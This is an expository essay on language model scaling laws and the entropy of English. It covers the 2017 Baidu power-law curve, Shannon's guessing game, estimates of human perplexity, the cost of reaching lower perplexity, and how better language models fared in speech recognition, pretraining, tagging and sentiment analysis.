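In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained recurrent networks on increasingly large samples of the One Billion Word corpus and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If the trend continues beyond the largest sample, the curve can be used to calculate how much text and how large a network are needed to reach a lower perplexity. It doesn't show the lowest possible loss or how well people predict text, and estimates of both were much rougher.

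### A power law in the amount of text

A learning curve is a power law if the loss L depends on the number of training words m as

L(m) = α × m^(−β)

Taking logarithms gives log L = log α − β × log m, so the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The constant α sets the line's height, and the exponent β sets its steepness. Every doubling of the text multiplies the loss by 2^(−β).

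Hestness and colleagues shuffled the corpus and drew samples from 0.1% to 40% of it, each about twice as large as the one before. They limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words to save computation. On each sample they trained networks of many sizes, without dropout, and kept the one with the lowest loss on a common validation text. Each point on the curve therefore belongs to a different network. A single network's loss would level off once the network ran out of capacity. In the group's speech recognition experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

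For word models the exponent was −0.0656, with an uncertainty of 1%. The effect of more text is steady but small:

| Increase in training text | Fall in loss | A perplexity of 30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.4% | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 14% | 18.6 |
| 100 times | 26% | 12.4 |

The number of parameters in the best network grew as the amount of text to the power 0.69, so ten times as much text needed about five times as many parameters. Character models, trained on up to 4% of the corpus, had a slightly steeper learning curve, with an exponent of about −0.09.

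Earlier theory had predicted much faster learning, with exponents of −0.5 or −1. Halving the typical error in an estimate of a coin's bias, for example, takes four times as many flips. At the Baidu exponent, halving the loss of a word model would take about 39,000 times as much text. Part of the difference arises because the coin error is measured from the true probability and can shrink to zero, while a language model's loss also includes whatever is unpredictable in the text.

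### Height and slope

The LSTMs and the recurrent highway networks had nearly the same slope despite quite different internal designs. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but they gained as much from additional text. In the character models, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, lowered the loss by about 5% and barely changed the exponent, but Adam required 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

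A simple argument shows how a better design can leave the slope alone. Suppose it learns as much from m words as the old design learns from c × m words, where c is the same for every sample. Its loss is then

α × (c × m)^(−β) = (α × c^(−β)) × m^(−β)

which changes the height of the line but not its exponent. The argument does not explain why c should be constant. Hestness and colleagues had no theory of the exponent and suspected that it depends on the structure of the task. That is plausible for language, where more text mainly adds rarer words and constructions, and every network meets them at the same rate.

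Because loss falls so slowly as text is added, better training of a given design can replace a great deal of data. The 5% gain from Adam has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much text, and a 5% gain in a word model would match the effect of 2.2 times as much. Training improvements of this kind lowered scores on the Penn Treebank.

The claim of a common slope also has a narrow basis. The paper's appendix lists an exponent of −0.070 for the highway networks and −0.066 for the LSTMs. Over the 400-fold range of the experiment, that difference changes the loss by only 2.4%, but it matters more in a long extrapolation. Both designs are gated recurrent networks, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of network.

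Word models began to do worse than the fitted line predicted once the training set reached 10% of the corpus, and character models once it reached 2%. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text behind each update of the weights). The search closed much of the gap, and the word models ended on the line or just above it. Their explanation is reasonable, but they tuned the models above the line more than those on it, which favors a straight line. Memory and time also limited the largest runs. The longest took six weeks, and the experiments in all fields together used about 50 years of GPU time.

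### The entropy floor

A pure power law cannot hold forever, because the loss would approach zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss must remain however good the model is. Hestness and colleagues expected a learning curve to have three parts: a flat start where the model can only guess, a power law, and a final level that no amount of data can improve. They observed the final level only in toy problems.

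The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text. If a fair coin produces the sequence, the best prediction gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2 loses 0.32 bits on every head and 2.32 on every tail, an average of 1.32. In general,

loss of the model = entropy of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities

and the penalty is never negative. Brown and colleagues relied on this in 1992 when they presented their 1.75 bits per character as an upper bound on the entropy of English. Their model predicted each word from the previous two and had learned from 583 million words. They tested it on almost six million characters that had played no part in its construction. That condition is essential, since a model built with knowledge of the test text could simply give it a probability of 1.

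Brown and colleagues did not think their bound was close to the true entropy of English. They called predicting a word from the previous two "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view and challenged other researchers to lower the bound. A better model can lower it, but nobody can tell from the model's score how much further it could fall, because the loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's own error, and the two can't be observed separately.

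### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used human guesses to set upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English. In a 26-letter alphabet, the uncertainty about the next letter was 4.14 bits from letter frequencies alone, 3.56 bits given the previous letter and about 3.3 bits given the previous two. Frequency tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon relied on English speakers' knowledge of what tends to come next.

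In Shannon's game, a player guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until the guess is right, and then moves on to the following letter. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the player's first guess was right 79 times. Shannon recorded the number of guesses for each letter. This list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn it back into letters. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H per letter lies between two limits:

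Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

The gap exists because a guess shows which letter the player prefers but not how strongly. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. If the odds are 80 to 20 at every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the player is instead certain at 60% of the letters and finds two candidates equally likely at the other 40%, the first guess is still right 80% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. The formulas give exactly these two values.

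For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the player saw the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right in 80 of the samples, and the limits on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These figures are rough, since the upper limit rose from 1.7 to 2.1 when the player saw 14 letters instead of 13, which can only be chance. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, a later simulation of the game, gave a similar range of 0.678 to 1.431 bits per character.

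In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) removed the ambiguity by having players bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A player who puts half of the available money on the right letter ends up with 13.5 times the original amount. The share bet on each letter acts as its probability, so this bet has a loss of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Combining the players' bets on the same biography gave an estimate of about 1.25 bits per character, close to Shannon's upper limit.

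Shannon used an average word length of 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space. His limits therefore correspond to 3.3 and 7.15 bits per word, or perplexities of about 10 and 142, and the betting estimate gives a perplexity of about 117. None of these figures transfers exactly to the One Billion Word benchmark, which consists of news and includes punctuation, capitals and digits. The range is also so wide that the 2016 record of 30 for a single network could have been close to the lowest achievable perplexity or far above it.

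The floor also depends on how much of the earlier text the predictor can see. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four transformers at different context lengths. With 100 characters of context, the loss on web text was within Shannon's limits. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested, with no sign of levelling off, although on poetry the loss seemed to reach a plateau. The floor for long web documents was therefore still unknown in 2025, and Scheibner and colleagues do not rule out that it is zero.

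The sentences in the One Billion Word benchmark are shuffled, so a predictor sees on average only about a dozen earlier words, or some 65 characters. The lowest achievable perplexity must therefore be higher than for continuous articles, and Shannon's experiment with 100 letters is the more relevant guide.

### From 33.6 to 12

In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (2017), Shen, Oualil and colleagues at Saarland University tried to estimate how far language models were from human performance by having people rate text the models wrote. They took 400 sentences from the One Billion Word corpus and kept the first eight words of each. Each of 24 language models completed every sentence by repeatedly adding the most probable next word. Then 288 people rated the completions and the original sentences on a four-point scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly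 human", with at least three ratings for each sentence.

The score of a model is the number of its sentences that people judged clearly human, divided by the number they judged clearly unhuman. Some of the results were:

| Model | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 73.7 | 0.60 |
| Simple recurrent network | 45.7 | 2.08 |
| LSTM, one layer of 2,048 units | 45.3 | 2.39 |
| LSTM, two layers of 2,048 units | 39.8 | 2.91 |
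| LSTM, one layer of 8,192 units, with dropout | 35.9 | 1.54 |
| LSTM, two layers of 4,096 units | 33.6 | 3.51 |
| Original sentences | | 7.95 |

Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores as a function of log perplexity. They extended the curve to 7.95, the score of the original sentences, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12. They treat this perplexity as a minimum requirement, since people judged even some of the original sentences to be clearly unhuman.

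The data cannot support this figure. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the distance from 33.6 to 12 is nearly half as long as the whole measured range, which began at 303. Only eight models scored above 1, and they span a much shorter distance than the extrapolation. A cubic curve has four adjustable constants, so it can follow these points closely and still take almost any path beyond them. The adjusted R² of 0.95 that Shen and colleagues report describes the fit only where there are data. The points are also noisy at the low-perplexity end, where the LSTM with a perplexity of 35.9 scored well below one with a perplexity of 45.3.

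Completing a sentence with the most probable word at each step is also a poor way to compare a model with a person, because it produces safe, generic phrases. The 5-gram model, for example, completed "Wednesday was the first day at school for" with "the first time in the history of the world". Even a perfect predictor might write dull sentences this way, since people do not always choose the most probable word.

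Shen and colleagues found support in Shannon's work, because 0.648 bits per letter and 5.5 letters per word give a perplexity of 11.8. But 0.648 is close to Shannon's lower limit on entropy, which is 0.6 bits per letter in his table, and a lower limit is not an estimate of how well people predict. His upper limit would have given a perplexity of 142.

The abstract adds that language models needed about 10 to 20 more years of research to reach human performance. The paper gives no calculation for this forecast. The single-model record on the benchmark had fallen by 0.54 nats in a little over two years. At that pace, the remaining 0.92 nats, from a perplexity of 30 to 12, would have taken less than four years. This extrapolation is not reliable either, but it shows that the forecast did not follow from recent progress.

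### How well people predict

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, rejected the figure of 12 because it relied on a long extrapolation, and tested people directly. Sixty participants read passages from the web and guessed each next token, and 29% of their 18,530 guesses were right. GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same texts, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were right 26% to 32% of the time.

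Predicting tokens puts people at a disadvantage because many tokens are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They also cite a study in which 50 people predicted the words of a podcast with 28% accuracy, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Shen's curve had put human accuracy at 40.5%, well above what either experiment found, although the texts were different.

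Accuracy ignores how confident a guess is, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. No one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, participants saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that GPT-2 had proposed, and said how likely each was relative to the other. Such ratios determine the probability of the real token y:

P(y) = 1 / Σₓ (P(x) / P(y))

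Suppose a vocabulary has three words, and a person considers one alternative twice as likely as the real word and the other just as likely as the real word. Relative to the real word, the likelihoods of the three words are 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 4, so the real word has a probability of 0.25. With a large vocabulary, a sample of alternatives gives an approximation, much as importance sampling does for the softmax.

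By this measure, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less secure than the one for accuracy because it rests on only 120 prompts, participants could choose from only 11 ratios, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Confident wrong answers raise perplexity sharply, so part of the human loss may come from inexperience with stating probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high, but they do not claim to have measured it precisely.

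The recurrent networks of 2017 may have predicted words better than people did, even though their sentences read worse. The best LSTM of Shen and colleagues ranked the right word first 36% of the time. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every continuation that someone else might have chosen, including names and facts that a human reader may not know. Human-level writing therefore does not correspond to any particular human perplexity. The figure of 12 that Shen and colleagues described as human perplexity was an estimate of the perplexity at which a model would write as well as people do.

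### What a perplexity of 12 would take

Whatever a perplexity of 12 would mean, the Baidu curve can be used to estimate its cost. Perplexities of 30 and 12 correspond to losses of 3.40 and 2.48 nats. Solving the power law for the amount of text gives

increase in text = (3.40 / 2.48)^(1/0.0656) ≈ 120

and the best network would grow by 120^0.69, or about 27 times. Starting from the 0.8 billion words of the benchmark and the 1.04 billion parameters of the network that scored 30.0, this means about 100 billion words and 28 billion parameters.

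The starting perplexity of 30 comes from an experiment with the benchmark's full vocabulary and a network with dropout, while the exponent comes from one with a 10,000-word vocabulary and no dropout. The result is also sensitive to the exponent. With the −0.070 that the appendix lists for highway networks, 89 times as much text would be enough. The target is far outside the measured range, at about 300 times the largest sample that Hestness and colleagues used.

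The assumption that there is no floor matters even more. With a floor E, the power law applies only to the part of the loss above it:

L(m) = E + A × m^(−b)

On the Baidu curve, the loss fell from about 5.3 nats at 0.1% of the corpus to about 3.6 at 40%. Curves with different floors can pass through both of these points:

| Assumed floor | Exponent above the floor | Text needed to go from 30 to 12 |
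|---|---|---|
| None | −0.066 | 120 times |
| 1 nat (perplexity 2.7) | −0.085 | 280 times |
| 2 nats (perplexity 7.4) | −0.123 | 5,500 times |

Within the measured range, the curve with a floor of 1 nat differs from the pure power law by at most 0.6%, and the one with a floor of 2 nats by about 1.7%. Small tuning errors could hide differences of that size. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the shape of the curve within that range, but hardly any about what it would take to reach a perplexity of 12.

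Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, made almost the same calculation to estimate what future computers would need. They found that going from 3.37 nats to the same target of 2.48 would require 100 times the text and 23 times the parameters. For character models, going from 1.30 to 0.70 bits would require 971 times the text and 456 times the parameters. They cite Shannon for both targets, which they describe as near the estimated lower limits of the entropy of English. If the true entropy is higher than the targets, no amount of text would be enough to reach them.

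The precision of these figures is misleading. The factor of 971 comes from an exponent of −0.09. The exponent of −0.092 printed in the same table would give a factor of about 840.

On a single processor of the time, one pass through the 77 billion words would have taken the projected word model about 84 years. Hestness and colleagues showed how to shorten this to about a week by using 2,048 processors and a projection layer like the one in the Google LSTMs. The obstacle for word models was therefore the amount of computing required more than any limit in principle. For the character model, they estimated 9,600 years per pass on one processor.

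Google had already trained on a corpus of that size when the Baidu curve appeared. In the mixture-of-experts experiments of early 2017, going from 10 to 100 billion words lowered the loss of the network with 65,536 experts by 7.7%, about half of what the Baidu curve predicts for ten times as much text. The comparison is not exact, because the number of experts stayed the same and the curve describes networks that grow with the corpus, but it does show that more text alone would not have been enough to achieve the predicted reduction.

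### Recurrent networks and transformers

The projections assumed that the networks would still be recurrent, but transformers began to replace them in 2018. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. LSTMs did about as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the start of a text, but worse on later ones. The LSTMs stopped benefiting from more context within the first hundred tokens, while the transformers kept improving. This agrees with the short memory that Google had measured in LSTMs in 2017. Much of the difference would not have shown up on the One Billion Word benchmark.

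Later work also indicates that architecture can change a learning curve's slope as well as shift the curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of computation and found different exponents, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. This does not contradict the Baidu result, which came from comparing recurrent networks with each other and varying the amount of text instead of computation.

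Recurrence itself was not necessarily the problem. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM whose recurrent layers can process a training text in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every amount of compute they tested.

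They attribute this to the computation needed to process context. A transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so this part of its computation quadruples when the text doubles in length, whereas in a recurrent network it only doubles. An xLSTM can therefore have more parameters for the same total computation. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of the best models against their size, both designs fell close to a single line, which supports this explanation.

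One reason for caution is that the researchers include Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and several of them work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM. Another is that both designs used training settings derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have put the transformers at a disadvantage. The transformers were also a standard 2023 type, without the forms of attention developed since that need less computation.

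Beck and colleagues include a constant for the floor in their formula for the loss, as is now usual:

L(N, D) = E + (A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−b))^g

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Because the floor E has its own term, the exponents in such a formula are not comparable with the 2017 exponent of −0.0656, which describes the entire loss.

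### Theories of the exponent

Two theories from 2026 give opposite accounts of where the exponents come from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from the text itself. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). In a training text of P tokens, random variation hides any link weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance where the two are equal:

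n = P^(1/(2c))

More text extends this distance. The uncertainty about the next token above the floor falls with context length n as n^(−g), so the loss above the floor falls with the amount of text P as P^(−g/(2c)). In an invented example with c = 1 and g = 0.3, this exponent is −0.15. A hundred times as much text then extends the usable context tenfold, which halves the loss above the floor.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in a collection of simple stories and in WikiText. From these measurements they predicted the slopes of transformers' learning curves, without fitting to the curves, and the predictions matched well. The theory would explain why different designs share a slope, since c and g are properties of the text. But it assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, and that the available context is much longer than that reach. Neither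 assumption fits the Baidu experiment well, because the LSTM had a short memory and the corpus consisted of single sentences in random order.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. They attribute the exponents to general features of training, above all the softmax, and predict that the loss above the floor is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −1/3. The text and the design of the network would change only the constants that multiply this power. This resembles the Baidu finding that better designs move the curve without changing its slope.

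The numbers agree less well. A curve with an exponent of −1/3 can pass through both ends of the Baidu curve only if the floor is at a perplexity of about 27, but combinations of models had already scored 23.7 on the same corpus in 2016, even with a much larger vocabulary, which makes prediction harder. Liu and Gore's theory describes large transformers that see each piece of text only once, and it excludes models with too little training, so it may not apply to small LSTMs from 2017.

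## What better language models did on other tasks

Researchers can use a learning curve to predict how far a model's loss will fall, but not whether the model will become more useful. By 2017 they had put language models inside speech recognizers and translation systems, reused trained networks for other tasks, and tested a few models directly on grammar and comprehension. Many of these attempts succeeded, but very few compared models that differed only in perplexity. The evidence that language models helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that models with lower perplexity helped more.

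### Speech recognition and translation

A speech recognizer uses a language model to choose between transcripts that sound alike, such as "the dog barked" and "the dog parked". An acoustic model scores how well each transcript matches the sound. The recognizer adds the language model's log probability, multiplied by a weight, to this score and picks the transcript with the highest total. With a weight of 2, if the language model gives "barked" 20 times the probability of "parked", the recognizer picks "barked" unless the acoustic model favors "parked" by more than 20², or 400, to 1.

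In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hwang and Sung (2016) used this weight in a recognizer for *Wall Street Journal* sentences and changed only the language model. Their four models all predict characters and have four layers. The two hierarchical models combine layers that reset at every word with layers that update only at word boundaries and carry information across the sentence. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

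| Language model | Parameters | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 512 units per layer | 7.4 million | 93.3 | 8.36% |
| LSTM, 1,024 units per layer | 29.5 million | 82.4 | 7.85% |
| Hierarchical LSTM, 512 units per layer | 8.5 million | 73.6 | 7.79% |
| Hierarchical LSTM, 1,024 units per layer | 33.7 million | 69.2 | 7.78% |

Enlarging the ordinary LSTM saved 0.18 bits per word and removed 6% of the word errors. The better hierarchical network saved another 0.25 bits, but the error rate fell by only 0.07 percentage points, or about one word in 1,400. Hwang and Sung describe perplexity and word errors as strongly correlated. The two measures rank the four models in the same order, but nearly all of the reduction in errors came from enlarging the LSTM. The acoustic model stayed the same throughout and may have caused most of the remaining errors.

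Williams and colleagues compared models with a larger difference in perplexity. On transcripts of TED talks, their network with 8,192 units had a perplexity 48% below that of the 5-gram model, a reduction of 0.94 bits per word. They used networks of this size to re-rank the candidate transcripts from two speech recognizers. Word errors fell by an average of 18% compared with re-ranking by the n-gram model alone.

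A 3,520-unit network did the same job in an English-to-Russian translation system and raised its BLEU score from 32.34 to 33.45. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Williams and colleagues also compressed a 1,024-unit network to 10 megabytes for typing on mobile phones. The correct next word was among its top three suggestions 17% more often than with an n-gram model.

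In all of these applications, another component proposed the candidates, and the language model estimated which text was more likely, as it had learned to do in training. The gains show that this estimate was useful in practice, but not that the network had learned anything it could use for a different purpose.

### Pretraining a classifier

Classifying documents is a different purpose. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, first trained an LSTM to predict the next word in unlabeled text and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. They compared the result with a classifier that started from random weights. A third version started from an autoencoder, a network that reads a whole document into its state and then has to reproduce it. The error rates were:

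| Task | Random start | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews: positive or negative | 13.50% | 7.64% | 7.24% |
| Rotten Tomatoes review sentences: positive or negative | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups: topic of a message | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| DBpedia: category of a Wikipedia summary | 13.64% | 1.50% | 2.34% |

Language-model pretraining helped on three of the four tasks. The IMDB error rate with pretraining is uncertain, because the paper gives 7.64% in its table and 8.98% in its text, but both are far below the 13.50% without pretraining. On Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining made results slightly worse, by about 15 sentences in a test set of roughly 1,070. Dai and Le attribute the small differences on this task to its short texts. Rotten Tomatoes reviews average 22 words and IMDB reviews 241, and LSTMs are harder to train on long documents.

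This explanation also suggests that part of the benefit had little to do with knowledge of language. On IMDB, training from random weights became unstable when Dai and Le added units or backpropagated errors further through the text, and autoencoder pretraining fixed the problem. On DBpedia, they also stabilized training without pretraining, by having the network predict the category after every character and weighting the loss for later predictions more heavily. This change alone lowered the error from 13.64% to 1.32%, slightly below the error with language-model pretraining.

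The method also worked on small photographs, which the network read one row of pixels at a time. Training a two-layer LSTM to predict the next row before training it to classify the photographs lowered its error from 26.0% to 18.0%, while pretraining it as an autoencoder lowered the error only to 25.1%. On text, the autoencoder did about as well as the language model. Dai and Le suggest that next-word prediction is a short-term goal, so the LSTM's state may keep only what helps with the next few words.

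Dai and Le also tested whether more unlabeled text helps, but only with the autoencoder. Training it on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews lowered its error on Rotten Tomatoes from 20.3% to 16.7%. They reported no perplexities, so their results support training a network on prediction before another task but don't show that better prediction leads to better results on that task.

*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to networks that turn one text into another, as in translation. In these networks, an encoder reads the source text and a decoder writes the output. Without the encoder, the decoder is essentially a language model of the output language. The method therefore trains a language model on each language and copies their weights into the encoder and decoder before training on translated sentences.

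### Language models of different quality in a name tagger

Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, came closer to testing perplexity itself. Their main task was marking the names of people, places, organizations and other things in Reuters news. Context matters because "Central" is part of an organization's name in "A Central Bank spokesman" and part of a country's name in "The Central African Republic".

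They ran each sentence through a language model trained on the One Billion Word corpus and gave its state at every word to a separate tagging network as additional input. The language model's weights stayed fixed. Since a forward model has read only the words up to that point, they also tried adding a backward model, which reads from right to left and predicts the preceding word. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall R (the share of actual names that the tagger finds):

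F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Forward language model | Perplexity | F1 without backward model | F1 with backward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.87 | |
| One layer of 2,048 units | 47.7 | 91.40 | 91.62 |
| Google's two layers of 8,192 units | 30.0 | 91.66 | 91.93 |

The backward model was the same in both cases, with 2,048 units and a perplexity of 47.3. Replacing the smaller forward model with Google's record LSTM reduced cross-entropy by 0.67 bits per word and raised F1 by 0.26 to 0.31 points. Each score is an average of ten runs, which varied so little that chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain is still modest, since the smaller forward model had already added 0.53 points, and adding a backward model with 2,048 units helped about as much as the improvement in perplexity.

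Lower perplexity may not be the only cause of the gain. Google's network also built its inputs from the letters of each word, had a second layer, and passed 1,024 numbers per word to the tagger instead of 512. The experiment shows that a larger and better language model was more useful to the tagger, but not which of its advantages produced the gain.

The amount of training text had a clearer effect. Peters and colleagues trained a small language model only on the tagger's own labeled news stories, about one four-thousandth as much text. Adding this model to the tagger lowered F1 slightly, to 90.79. Enlarging the tagger without any language model didn't help either, so the improvement did not come from extra parameters alone.

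Language-model states alone did not match an ordinary tagger. When Peters and colleagues removed the tagger's recurrent layers and predicted the labels almost directly from these states, F1 was 88.17, compared with 90.87 for the ordinary tagger. The language model complemented the tagger, especially when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labeled training sentences, adding the language models raised F1 from 67.66 to 71.01.

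Language models trained on news also raised a tagger's F1 from 49.93 to 54.05 on the task of finding research topics, methods and materials in scientific papers. Of the tagging results, this is the best evidence that the networks had learned something fairly general about English, though the tagger still needed labeled examples from the papers.

### A unit that tracks sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) asked whether a network that predicts single bytes would learn anything as abstract as a reviewer's opinion. They trained it on text close to the intended task, 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014. The reviews totaled 38 billion bytes, nearly 400 times the size of enwik8. They used a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units because this type had learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in early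 trials.

The network made one pass through the Amazon reviews, which took a month on four GPUs, and reached 1.12 bits per byte. This score can't be compared with scores on enwik8 because the texts are too different. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018) describes training a network of the same type and size on the reviews in four hours with 128 GPUs.

To classify a text, Radford and colleagues let the network read it to the end and took the final contents of the 4,096 memory cells, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Call these numbers h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. A simple classifier then calculated

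P(positive) = σ(w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆ × h₄₀₉₆ + b)

where σ is the logistic function. Labeled examples determined only the weights w and the constant b, while the network itself did not change. Training also penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty drives the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero, so the classifier relies on as few units as it can.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record was 90.2%, from an average of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labeled sentences to match that record and 11 to match an established convolutional network. Both earlier systems had trained on 6,920.

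The researchers found the sentiment unit while training this classifier, because the penalty left surprisingly few units in use. After the network had read an IMDB review, the sentiment unit's value usually fell into one of two clearly separate ranges, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a linear classifier using all 4,096 units, a difference of about 145 of the 25,000 test reviews.

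The network learned this unit without labels, but the researchers needed labeled reviews to find it and set the threshold. They could then follow its value through a text, where words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused large shifts. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit was therefore not just adding up positive and negative words as they appeared.

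Radford and colleagues also had the network generate reviews one byte at a time while they held the unit at 1 or −1. At 1 it wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints, such as "A waste of time and money." All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, possibly because the training text had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

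Changing the unit changed the text, so the network was using the unit for prediction. The accuracy figures could not establish this, because a unit might correlate with sentiment without influencing what the network predicts. The result makes sense for a corpus of reviews, where an unhappy customer is more likely to write "broken" or "refund" next. However, the evidence consists of sample texts, with no count of how often the steering worked.

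OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, released in December 2017, offers limited evidence on whether sentiment classification improves as a language model's loss falls. It compares two kinds of LSTM with about 100 million parameters each. One was an ordinary network, and the other had nearly 20,000 units, about five times as many, but left out most of the possible connections. The wider network lowered the loss from 1.059 to 1.048 bits per character and did better on every sentiment dataset. Its error on IMDB was 5.01%, compared with a previous record of 5.91%. But it also gave the classifier about five times as many inputs, which could have improved classification even without a lower loss.

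### Where the review model fell short

The success was confined mostly to short review texts. The table compares the accuracy of the review model with the best other result that Radford and colleagues list for each task:

| Task | Review model | Best other result |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Film-review sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
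| Sentences from Amazon reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Stanford sentences, finer grades of sentiment | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Whole reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Positive or negative opinion (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Same meaning or not (Microsoft paraphrases) | 75.0% | 77.4% |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because these Amazon sentences almost certainly overlap with the network's training text.

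On Yelp, the best-performing method was a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words and captured word order only within them. The review model had an early advantage because it came close to its best accuracy with about ten labeled reviews. Ten thousand times as many labels added little more than one percentage point, an effect that Radford and colleagues call a "capacity ceiling".

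They offer several explanations. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. A network that reads bytes may also represent mainly the last few sentences of a long review. Finally, when the network is fixed, additional labels can only adjust the weights of the linear classifier on top of it, while a system trained throughout for the task can keep learning. Dai and Le avoided this last limit by continuing to train the whole network on the labeled data.

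The result on semantic relatedness was worse. In this task, called SICK, a system rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and researchers compare its ratings with people's. The sentences come from descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The review model's ratings had a correlation of 0.792 with the human ratings. An LSTM built around the grammatical structure of sentences reached 0.868, and skip-thought, a network trained on novels to predict the sentences before and after each one, reached 0.858.

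Radford and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference between captions and product reviews, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model does worse as the text becomes less like a review. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same network on broader text. The network captured opinion very well but was rather poor at representing what sentences are about. Sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews, so success on sentiment could not show that the network had learned other aspects of meaning equally well.

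### Words that depend on the whole passage

Testing word prediction on carefully chosen text avoids two complications of classification tests, which depend on labels and on how researchers reuse the network. For *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues collected passages whose last word is easy to guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one, a woman tells a man that he only has to click the shutter. The last sentence ends with him taking the camera, and "camera" is the word to predict.

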